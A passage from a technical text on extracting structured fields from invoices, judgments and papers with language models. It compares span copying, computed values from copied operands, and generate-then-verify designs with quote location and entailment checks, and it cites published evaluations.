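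Separate heads were also hard to train. Dasigi and colleagues tried a model for QASPER that predicted the answer type and then used a different head for each type. It did much worse than a model that generated every answer as text, including the extractive ones. Even with the correct evidence, the text-generating model had an F1 of 54.2 on extractive answers and 25.0 on abstractive ones. Abstractive answers are harder to score by word overlap, and people also scored lower on them.

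### Copying first, then parsing

Many inferred values are only one conversion away from a span. *Attend, Copy, Parse* divides the work accordingly. For each field, the system finds the relevant string, copies it and rewrites it in the required format:

a = Attend(page image, words)

c = Copy(a, words)

y = Parse(c, context)

The first step gives an attention weight to every sequence of up to four words on the page, which is enough for "3 March 2026". The second adds up the character codes of these sequences, weighted by attention. The third is a small network that differs by field. Invoice numbers pass through unchanged, the date parser writes ten characters in ISO order, and the amount parser either copies or generates each character. The context helps with a date such as "02/03/2018", which is more likely to mean 2 March on a German invoice than on an American one.

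All three steps are differentiable, so training can trace an error in the final value back through the parser to the attention weights. The system therefore learns from archives that record only the value. It can learn to attend to "3 March 2026" to produce "2026-03-03", even though searching the document for the recorded value would find no text to label.

Palm and colleagues tested it on 28,912 invoices from suppliers that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with the service's existing product, which classified single words. "Found by search" is the share of recorded values that they could locate in the document after parsing dates and amounts.

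| Field | Found by search | Attend, Copy, Parse | Existing product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Order number | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Date | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Total before tax | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Tax amount | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Tax rate | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

For the invoice number, p is 0.90 and the accuracy is 0.87, so a is about 0.97. Better selection could raise accuracy by at most 3 points, to the ceiling of 0.90.

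Accuracy on the tax rate is above its supposed ceiling. Many invoices charge no tax but don't print a zero, and the amount parser learned to write this inferred value, which the copying step can't supply. The existing product exceeded the ceiling on three fields, apparently because a rule chose the amounts jointly so that they added up. Without the rule, its accuracy on the total fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

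As built, the system guarantees very little, because its copying step is a weighted average and can blend strings. Suppose the attention is 0.4 on "150", 0.3 on "240" and 0.3 on "2026". The most likely first character is then "2", the second "5" and the third "0", and the text ends there, giving "250", which isn't in the invoice. The parser can also introduce new digits, as the generated zero shows.

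A developer can restore most of the guarantee by copying only the string with the highest weight and replacing the learned parser with ordinary code. The copied string then occurs at a known position, and the conversion gives the same result each time. The model can still choose the wrong string, and the code can still misread an ambiguous format. For example, a fixed rule for reading "02/03/2018" gives the wrong date for invoices from countries that use the other order.

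### Copied evidence and a separate value

Some values need more interpretation than a parser can provide. A system can still copy the evidence and let a model decide what follows from it. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, use this approach to turn Slovak judgments on traffic offences into data for legal research. Their pipeline has four steps after the researchers have defined the fields:

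1. A language model copies out the passages that support each field.
2. Software aligns each passage with the judgment.
3. The software puts numbered tags around the aligned passages, so that "15 March 2024" might become span s2.
4. A normalisation step refers to the passages by their numbers and converts them into a standard format or a category.

The tags keep the original wording next to the final value. In one judgment, for example, a person drove at 22:05 and then took two breath tests, which showed 1.27 milligrams of alcohol per litre at 22:08 and 1.09 at 22:42. The tags let a reviewer see which reading and which time the system used.

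The researchers tested the pipeline on 200 descriptions of drunk driving with the model GPT-5.6 Terra. They scored evidence as correct if it overlapped the reference passage by at least half. The table gives results for a selection of fields, using the second version of the instructions:

| Field | Evidence correct (percent) | Value correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the offence | 98.5 | not reported |
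| Vehicle type | 78.9 | 94.5 |
| Substance used | 63.9 | 92.3 |
| Refused testing | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| Licence status | 34.5 | 65.5 |
| Reason for the check | 9.8 | 15.6 |

Models often give the correct value but point to the wrong evidence. For the substance, the gap between the value and evidence scores is 28 points. A model can correctly name alcohol while pointing to a different passage from the one the annotators chose, so a correct value doesn't prove that its tag leads to the right passage.

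Licence status shows a limit of any method that relies on evidence spans. If a judgment doesn't mention that the driver's licence was missing or revoked, the researchers have to decide whether to treat it as valid, because no passage contains the answer. QASPER has similar cases, where annotators answered "no" because a paper never mentioned something. An extraction system needs an explicit rule for such cases, and without one, null is the safer default.

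Clearer rules seem to help a great deal. The model got 51.8 percent of the categorised values right with the first version of the instructions and 69.6 percent after the researchers revised the definitions. Human annotators also agreed with each other more often after the revision, though they had had more practice by then. Repeating a run is a poor substitute for clear rules. On licence status, two runs of the same model had an agreement score of 0.90 with each other, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but only 0.51 with the reference.

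For these values, the method guarantees only the position of the evidence. Once the software has aligned a passage, that passage is real text at a known place in the source. However, the first step has no copying mask, so the model may miscopy the passage, and if a phrase occurs twice, the software may match the wrong occurrence. The normalisation step can produce any value, so a later check has to test whether the value follows from the passages.

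For a second set of 200 judgments, about people who drove despite a ban, the researchers replaced open span selection with direct questions and fixed answer formats. Agreement with the reference was above 0.9 for seven of the eleven fields. The offences and fields differed, so comparing the two sets doesn't show how much the new format contributed. The researchers also dropped the separate evidence step that made the first design traceable.

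### Marking each field as copied or inferred

The three largest cloud providers now let users specify in a schema, for each field, whether the value must come from the text. The descriptions here are based on the providers' documentation from mid-2026.

Amazon Bedrock Data Automation distinguishes explicit from implicit fields. According to AWS's *Blueprints*, an implicit field holds information that differs from how it appears in the document, so even removing the dashes from "111-22-3333" makes a field implicit. The output includes the type of extraction and, for documents, the page where the service found the result. AWS's *Creating blueprints* calls the setting the inference type and states that images support only inferred fields.

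Azure Content Understanding can extract values as they appear, generate them freely, or classify them into fixed categories, according to Microsoft's *What is a Content Understanding analyzer?* A field that uses extraction must also return a source location and a confidence score. If the developer doesn't choose a method, the service does. Microsoft defines extraction more loosely than Amazon does. One example in the guide extracts a total as a "number", although an invoice would normally print it with a currency sign and perhaps a comma.

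Google Cloud's *Custom extractor with generative AI* describes extraction as the default in Google Document AI and derived fields as a preview feature. A derived field can hold a country inferred from an address or a count of the rows in a table. The guide recommends extracting the currency if the document has a clear sign such as "€", and deriving it if the sign is "$", which several currencies share. Google Cloud's *Document AI V1 API* specifies that the software interface labels each returned value as extracted or derived.

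| Service | Setting for copied values | Setting for other values | Source location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | explicit | implicit, also called inferred | page number for documents |
| Microsoft | extract | generate or classify | required for extracted fields, optional for others |
| Google | extract | derived | text and page position for extracted fields, none for derived ones |

With these settings, a developer can have the invoice number, the shipping city and the purchase order number copied and let a model infer the other four fields. The ceiling no longer applies to the inferred fields, and a reviewer knows which values to distrust. But the inferred fields lose the guarantee entirely. Google's service returns them without a location, so the values that most need checking are the hardest to trace. It also generates derived fields separately for each page, which makes a total over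 several pages unreliable.

Copied fields may keep more or less of the source wording, depending on how each service enforces the setting. The guides define the modes but don't describe a span-pointing head or a logit mask behind them, so a developer who needs a strict guarantee should test whether every extracted value matches the text at its reported location.

If someone marks the purchase order number as inferred in the schema because some suppliers print it in an odd format, the model is again free to write "PO-0417". It is safer to copy the number as printed and then remove spaces or dashes with a program.

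### Calculating the due date and the total from copied operands

Most of the invoice's inferred values don't require a model to write anything. They follow from spans by fixed rules, so a system can copy the operands and leave the rest to code. The schema would ask for these spans instead of the final values:

| Operand | Offsets | Copied text |
|---|---|---|
| invoice date | 14–26 | "3 March 2026" |
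| payment period | 47–54 | "30 days" |
| hours | 68–70 | "12" |
| hourly rate | 81–84 | "150" |
| other charges | 95–98 | "240" |
| currency sign | 80–81 | "€" |

A short program then fills in the four fields:

```
invoice_date = parse_date("3 March 2026")   -> 2026-03-03
due_date     = invoice_date + 30 days       -> 2026-04-02
total        = 12 * 150 + 240               -> 2040
currency     = lookup("€")                  -> EUR
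```

A pointing head or constrained tagging can supply all six operands with their positions. The model does not generate the total, 2040, so the copying mask no longer conflicts with it. Each calculated value comes with a list of the spans used to compute it, which the coding agents in *ExtractBench Pro* often failed to provide.

The ceiling changes as well. Suppose the system selects each span correctly with probability a, independently of the others, and the formulas are right. A value that depends on k spans is then correct with probability aᵏ. If rₖ is the share of fields that depend on k spans, the expected accuracy is

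accuracy = Σ rₖ × aᵏ.

Four of the invoice's six non-null fields now depend on one span, the due date on two, and the total on three. If a is 0.97, as for the invoice numbers in *Attend, Copy, Parse*, the due date is correct 94 percent of the time and the total 91 percent. Average accuracy on the six fields rises from 32 to 96 percent. The gain shrinks as calculations get longer. A sum of 30 copied numbers would be correct only about 40 percent of the time, which may be one reason conditional aggregation is difficult.

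The system now guarantees that every operand appears in the source text at the position given, and that the arithmetic is correct. It doesn't guarantee that every relevant operand is included. If the system overlooks the travel charge, the program calculates 12 × 150 and returns 1800, with two genuine spans as evidence. The guarantee also doesn't cover the assumptions built into the formula, so the due date would be wrong for a supplier whose terms count from the end of the month.

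With hundreds of suppliers, one formula per field won't be enough. The designer can write several, such as one for hourly work and another for a printed subtotal, and let the model choose among them. The model can then choose the wrong formula as well as the wrong span, but it chooses from a short list that a person has reviewed. A more flexible system lets the model write the formula itself. The software should then accept only references to copied spans and a few approved constants. If the model may also type numbers, it can write "2040" as the entire formula, and the value no longer has to come from the document.

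## Generating freely and checking afterwards

When no prepared formula fits a field, a system can have the model write the value and give evidence for it. This generate-then-verify design works with any interface that returns text, but how much a user can trust the values depends on the checks that follow.

### From a value and a quote to a decision

For each field, the model returns a value and one or more supporting quotes. For the invoice's total, the output might be:

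```json
{
  "field": "total",
  "value": 2040,
  "quotes": ["12 hours at €150", "Travel: €240"]
}
```

The software then runs two checks:

```
value, quotes = model(document, field)

if value is null:
    return null

spans = [locate(quote, document) for quote in quotes]

if there are no quotes, or a span is missing:
    fail("quote not found")
else if not supports(text of the spans, field, value):
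    fail("value not supported")
else:
    return value, spans
```

The `locate` function searches the document for the quote. The `supports` function tests whether a passage supports a statement (an entailment check), usually by calling a second model. If a check fails, the system can query the model again, return null or send the field to a person.

This code accepts every null without checking it, so if the invoice had a purchase order number and the model returned null, neither check would detect the error.

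### Why searching for the value is not enough

A simpler pipeline skips the quotes and searches the document for the value. This test can accept wrong values and reject correct ones. The invoice doesn't mention tax, but an invented tax rate of "12" passes because the invoice contains "12 hours", while the correct total, 2040, fails.

Accidental matches are common even in a text this short. Ten of the 90 two-digit numbers occur somewhere in the invoice's digits, so a random one would pass about 11 percent of the time. Even if the software only accepts matches to complete numbers, "12" and "30" still pass. A 50-page contract probably contains most two-digit numbers.

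Quotes help in both cases. The total can pass because both quotes supporting it appear in the invoice. For the tax rate, the model has to quote its evidence. It might quote "12 hours", which the software would find in the invoice, but the entailment check can then reject the specific claim that this quote supports the tax rate.

### Locating the quote

An exact search is the strictest test, and it rejects many good quotes. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, had Gemini Flash 2.0 copy the description of the offence out of Slovak criminal judgments. They compared 100 of these extracts with the matching passages in the source, character by character:

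| Similarity to the source (percent) | Extracts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 26 |
| 95–99 | 71 |
| 90–94 | 2 |
| 80–89 | 1 |

An exact search would have rejected 74 of the 100 extracts, although almost all of them were close copies. The extracts averaged about 1,260 characters, so even one that was 99 percent similar to the source would have about a dozen wrong characters. A quote of three or four words is much more likely to be exact.

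Normalised matching ignores differences that rarely matter. The software might convert both texts to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation before it searches, so that line breaks and stray spaces don't cause failures. But this also removes the boundaries between values. The start of the invoice becomes "invoice04173march2026", so an invented invoice number of "04173" would pass. Reducing each run of spaces to one space and keeping the punctuation between numbers is safer.

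Fuzzy matching accepts a quote if it is similar enough to some passage. A common measure of the similarity of two strings a and b is

similarity = 1 − d / (|a| + |b|),

where |a| and |b| are their lengths and d is the smallest number of characters that have to be deleted or inserted to turn one into the other. Replacing a character counts as one deletion and one insertion.

Suppose a contract states a price of "$1,200,000" and the model writes "$1,280,000". Both strings have ten characters and d is 2, so the similarity is 90 percent and the wrong price passes a threshold of 80 percent. The same error lowers the similarity less in a longer quote. "Travel: €250." is 92 percent similar to the invoice's "Travel: €240." If the invoice said "This invoice does not replace invoice 0398", a quote that left out the "not" would still be 95 percent similar.

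Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because a 100-character quote with one wrong digit is still 99 percent similar to the source. A 99 percent threshold would already reject many of the harmless Slovak extracts.

A better approach is to use fuzzy matching only to find the passage, then replace the model's wording with the source text. Bendová and colleagues did this with every extract from the judgments, so their dataset contains only verbatim passages. In the contract example, the software would have the source's "$1,200,000" alongside the model's value of 1,280,000, and a simple comparison would reveal the conflict.

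### When the checker reads a different text

The largest measured cause of unfindable quotes is a mismatch between two readings of the same page. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted facts from 2,000 research papers to build a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each fact as a triple, such as "the climate model CESM2 has the component CAM6", and quoted a supporting passage. Software then searched for the passage with fuzzy matching.

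| Similarity required (percent) | Evidence not found (percent) | Without tables and figures (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 75 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 70 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The paper calls these hallucination rates, but most of the failures came from tables and figures. Gemini read the PDF files directly, while the search used text from a separate program, olmOCR 2, which rendered tables and captions differently. One rejected triple stated that a weather forecasting system has 137 model levels. The claim was plausible and its wording resembled the paper's, but the search couldn't find the quoted passage.

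A developer can avoid much of this by giving the model the same text that the software will search. The model then loses whatever that text leaves out, such as the layout of a table.

### How LangExtract assigns positions

Google's open-source library LangExtract has the model write extractions freely and then locates them in the source. Google's *Introducing LangExtract* states that the library maps every extracted entity to its exact character offsets. According to the README, however, a model may return text from the examples in the prompt instead of the document. LangExtract then leaves the position empty, and the developer can filter the extraction out.

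LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to a version of the library for the programming language Elixir, explains how the search works. The software splits the text into tokens, ignores capitals and tries these steps in order:

1. It considers all the extractions together and gives each at most one exact occurrence. The occurrences must follow the order of the model's output and must not overlap. Among the possible assignments, the software picks the one that matches the most tokens.
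2. For an extraction that is still without a position, it takes the first exact occurrence in the document.
3. If there is none, it looks for the longest stretch of source text that matches the beginning of the extraction.
4. Finally, it looks for a passage that contains enough of the extraction's words in the same order, after removing some word endings.

The first step handles repeated strings well if the model lists everything in document order. If it returns the billing city and then the shipping city, the two extractions of "Brno" are matched to the first and second occurrences. But if the schema includes only the shipping city, there is only one "Brno" to place. According to its documentation, LangExtract's aligner breaks ties by choosing the assignment that ends earliest, so it would choose the billing address. The extracted value would be right, but its position would point to the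 wrong line.

The third step can attach a position to a wrong value. Suppose the model returns "Payment due within 90 days" but the invoice says "30 days". An exact search fails, but the first three words match, so the software reports the position of "Payment due within", a span that doesn't include the number. LangExtract marks such results "lesser" to distinguish them from exact matches. A developer who keeps every extraction that has a position would accept the 90 days, so the filter should also check the status.

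Finally, the software computes the share of the extraction's words that it found in the source text. For example, the invoice's payment terms contain four of the five words in "payments due in 30 days", or 80 percent. If the share is below the threshold, the software assigns the extraction no position.

An earlier method, LMDX, which Google researchers presented in 2023, located values differently, using the page coordinates of each line of text. The prompt included these coordinates, and the model had to repeat them next to each value. Software then discarded any value whose text did not occur in the line with those coordinates. This would distinguish one "Brno" from the other if the two addresses on the invoice were on separate lines.

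### Checking references by their parts

Some values have an internal structure that allows a more reliable test than general similarity. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, extracted the legal questions and the cited laws and cases from about 330,000 Italian tax-court judgments. Their model, DeepSeek V3, sometimes invented references. The software accepted a reference to a law, a case or an administrative document if it passed any of these tests:

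- Its text occurred in the judgment after normalisation.
- A parser for legal references assigned it the same standard identifier as a reference in the judgment.
- Its number occurred in the judgment with its year no more than 100 characters away.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no numbers or identifiers. For these, the software required each principle to match text in the judgment and to appear in a list of 182 principles that two tax-law experts had drawn up.

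The experts evaluated the filter on 50 judgments with 264 extracted references:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or not a real principle | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Valid | 7 | 226 | 233 |

The filter reduced the share of bad references from 11.7 to 0.9 percent and lost 3 percent of the valid ones. With only 50 judgments, the 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 6.6 to 17.8 percent before filtering and from 0 to 2.3 percent afterwards. Of the 31 bad references, 20 were supposed legal principles, and 12 of those were phrases that occurred in the judgment but weren't legal principles. Checking only whether a phrase occurs in the judgment would have let those 12 through.

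Both bad references that survived the check were to court decisions. Each had a number and year that appeared together in the judgment, but the model had named the wrong court. This is the same kind of accidental match as the tax rate of "12", but such matches are far less likely when two numbers have to occur close together.

The filter was much less effective against selection errors. The experts considered only about 73 percent of the remaining references relevant to the legal question the model had attached them to. Most of the others were real references from the judgment that belonged to a different point. The model also explained why the court cited some of the references, and about 19 percent of those explanations were wrong. Piccioli and colleagues did not check such free text automatically, because this would require a second model that could also make mistakes.

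Missing values also went unnoticed. The model found between 70 and 82 percent of the legal questions, depending on which expert's list was the reference. The omissions were partly deliberate, since the prompt asked for only the one or two main questions.

### Testing whether the quote supports the value

Finding a quote in the source shows that the passage exists, but not that it supports the claim. Acharya and colleagues tested for support by sending each triple and its evidence to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, which answered "valid" or "invalid". This was the last of three checks. The first was a fixed rule that removed triples whose types didn't fit the schema.

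| Check | Triples removed | Of these, correct | Triples left | Correct among those left (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 39,964 | 94.1 |
| the triple fits the schema | 11,050 | 10,326 | 28,914 | 94.3 |
| the evidence occurs in the paper | 1,014 | 835 | 27,900 | 94.7 |
| the evidence supports the triple | 4,573 | 3,342 | 23,327 | 99.0 |

The entailment check accounted for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. By these counts, it rejected 84 percent of the wrong triples that reached it and 13 percent of the correct ones. But 73 percent of its rejections were mistakes, because correct triples outnumbered wrong ones by 18 to 1.

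Let b be the share of wrong values before the check, s the share of these that it catches, and r the share of correct values that it rejects. The share of rejections that are justified is then

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × r).

With b at 5.3 percent, 27 percent of the rejections are justified. If a better extraction model made errors in 1 percent of cases and the checker stayed the same, only 6 percent of the rejections would be justified. A checker that is good enough for a weak extraction model can therefore do more harm than good when used with a strong one.

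Some of the false rejections occurred because the checker had too little text. It rejected a triple in which the climate model FIO-ESM v2.0 contains the land model CLM4.0, because the quoted sentence described the upgrade to CLM4.0 without naming the parent model. People who knew the rest of the paper accepted the triple. The invoice's due date would have the same problem, since "Payment due within 30 days" does not support 2 April unless the checker also has the invoice date.

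Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a different prompt, also produced the figures for correct triples. Because the same model did the filtering, its evaluation may miss the filter's errors, but Acharya and colleagues also had three annotators with doctorates in related fields label 1,000 triples. By majority vote, 625 of the 631 triples that passed every check (99.0 percent) were correct, which agrees with the automatic figure. The annotators also accepted 79 percent of the sampled triples that the entailment check had rejected, which confirms that the check is too strict.

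In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators' majority on 97.7 percent of the 1,000 triples, though approving every triple would have produced about 94 percent agreement. Corrected for chance, the agreement score was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The comparison seems to have tested the prompt used for scoring, not the one in the pipeline, because Gemini and the majority disagreed on only 23 triples, and the pipeline's overruled rejections would have caused far more disagreements.

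The check took 27,900 calls, each with about 320 tokens of input and 7 of output. It cost about $3 in total, compared with roughly $400 for the extraction.

### Retry, null or a person

Retrying suits errors of form. Piccioli and colleagues reran a judgment until the output had no syntax errors and matched the schema. Syntax errors occurred in under 3 percent of cases and schema errors in under 5 percent. They found that a second attempt can differ from the first even with a fixed random seed and the software set to always take the most likely token, settings meant to prevent such differences.

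Repeating the extraction until a value passes a content check is riskier. Suppose an invoice has no purchase order number, the model invents a new one each time, and 5 percent of the inventions pass by accident. The probability that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The loop selects for errors that the check can't detect, much as training with an occurrence-based reward can. A safer design retries only once, with a prompt that includes the reason for the failure and offers null as an answer.

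The system in *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) normally returns null when a value fails a check. It collects facts about public datasets on battery ageing, such as cell chemistry, from web pages and research papers. Any value that isn't null must have evidence that occurs in the source and entails the value. The prompt forbids the model from filling gaps with background knowledge, for example by guessing the chemistry from a dataset's name.

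The system first reads the dataset's own web page and changes a value to null if its quote doesn't occur there. It then consults the research paper for fields that are still empty or have low confidence. If the two sources disagree, a reviewer can see both values with their quotes. The paper describes a string check that the quote occurs in the source, but no separate check that the quote entails the value, which the system leaves to the extracting model and the reviewers. The paper also reports no accuracy for the extracted facts, so it shows how to design such a pipeline but not how well one works.

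Zhu and colleagues also describe how to decide which values a person should review. Each value has a confidence score, and the system accepts it automatically if the score reaches a threshold τ. Let cov(τ) be the share of values accepted this way and risk(τ) the error rate among them. If reviewers correct every mistake they see, the share of wrong values in the final data is

risk(τ) × cov(τ).

Suppose a company extracts seven fields from each of 10,000 invoices and automatically accepts 80 percent of the values, of which 2 percent are wrong. Reviewers check the other 14,000 values, and 1,120 errors remain, or 1.6 percent of all values. A higher acceptance threshold reduces errors but sends more values to review. The company can set a stricter threshold for bank account numbers than for descriptions of goods.

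The error rates in the formula must be measured on a labelled sample. A confidence figure generated by the model, such as 95 percent, is not a substitute. Reviewers also miss some errors, especially when most of the values they see are correct.

### Citation interfaces

Some providers now copy the evidence themselves. The underlying pattern is called "deterministic quoting", a name the programmer Simon Willison credits to Matt Yeung. Software copies the quotation from the source so that the model can't alter it.

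The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* describes such a feature. The service splits a plain text or PDF document into sentences. As the model answers, it uses an internal format to mark which sentences support each part. The service then converts these marks into positions and copies the text. The result contains character offsets for plain text but only page numbers for PDF files, and the feature can't cite a scan without a text layer. Developers who want finer or coarser units can divide the document into blocks themselves. The copied text doesn't count as output, so a long quotation costs no more than a short one.

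For structured data, Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field and a citation for each line. The line for the shipping city might be "shipping_city: Brno", with a citation of "Ship to Brno." at characters 114 to 127. These positions show which address the model used, without an occurrence number or a fuzzy search. The developer's code then turns the lines into JSON. Asking for JSON alone still works, but the answer may contain few citations or none.

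In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation guaranteed that every citation contains a valid pointer to the supplied documents. This guarantee does not cover the extracted value, which the model writes freely, so the model could give "Prague" as the shipping city and cite "Ship to Brno." The November version of the documentation warns that the service does not guarantee a value or a citation for each field, and tells developers to check for both. For verbatim fields, a developer should also check that the value occurs in the cited sentence. Inferred values still need an entailment check or a calculation.

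Citing a sentence or page is a compromise, because the exact position is much harder to get right. On *ExtractBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, the best system for grounded values was LlamaExtract, the researchers' own product. Its F1 was 95.6 percent for the values alone, 84.9 percent when it also had to identify the right page, and 46.4 percent when it had to draw a box around the right words. General models and coding agents scored zero for location because they return no evidence unless the developer asks for it.

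### The three designs compared

The table compares the designs as they would handle an invoice like the example.

| | Pointing | Constrained generation | Generate-then-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | the value occurs at a known position | the value occurs; tagging also gives its position | the quote occurs, if the search is exact; none for the value |
| Access to the model | a trained output layer | its scores at every step | text output only |
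| Output per field | two positions, no written text | the value; for tagging, one copy of the document for all fields | the value and its quotes |
| Model calls | one per field, or one for all fields with models such as GLiNER2 | usually one per document | one per document, one short check per value, and any retries |
| Inferred values | only with a later calculation or conversion | the same; otherwise often a wrong span | possible, but only the entailment check tests them |
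| Absent values | null if its score is high enough | null or no tag, if the model chooses this in time | null from the model or after a failed check |
| Sign of failure | a low or narrow score | none in the output; a low feasible mass if the software records it | a missing quote or a failed check |

The coverage ceiling applies to the first two designs unless another program processes the copied spans. Generate-then-verify avoids the ceiling but produces longer output. On the invoice, the quotes for the six non-null fields total about 94 characters, or three quarters of the document's length. The share would be much smaller for a long contract with few fields.

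### Visible and hidden failures

Suppose the model assigns a high probability to an invented purchase order number. If it generates freely, it may return "PO-0417" and give the same string as its supporting quote. An exact search of the invoice won't find that string, so the system can return null or alert a person. Under a copying mask, the same model may instead return "0417", which does appear in the invoice, and nothing in the output marks the field as doubtful.

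The same difference appears with the total. A free model can return 2040 with two genuine quotes. The mask can change that total to "2026", and the only warning is a low feasible mass.

One argument for hard constraints is that checking afterwards also loses correct answers when their quotes can't be found. In the climate study, the judging model rated 835 of the 1,014 triples that failed the search for evidence (82 percent) as correct. Context-based prompting also lost 8.5 percent of its spans in this way. A mask would have ensured that those quotes could be found in the source.

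The 82 percent figure is probably somewhat too high. The judging model received the evidence as the extraction model had written it, so it would have accepted an invented passage that supported an invented triple. But many of the lost triples were surely correct, since most of the missing passages came from tables and figures that two programs had read differently.

This is a stronger argument against automatic deletion than against the check. Of the triples whose evidence the software could not find, 18 percent were wrong, compared with 5 percent of those whose evidence it found. Only 3.5 percent of the triples that reached the search failed it, so a person could review all the failures and recover the correct triples. A developer could also loosen the search for tables, where a mismatch is weak evidence of an error, and keep it strict for running text.

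Checking for a missing quote also catches few errors. The software found evidence for 1,473 of the 1,652 wrong triples that reached the search. Without the search, the final graph would have kept 845 more triples at the same 99.0 percent accuracy, because the entailment check caught most of the errors either way. Readers would have had no passage to look up for those 845 triples.

If a developer applies a copying mask to the quotes alone, or uses a citation interface, every quote will exist in the source, so a string search for the quote can no longer reveal an invented value. For example, the model might cite the genuine sentence "Invoice 0417, 3 March 2026." as evidence for the invented "PO-0417". The search would succeed, and only comparing the value with that sentence could expose the mistake.
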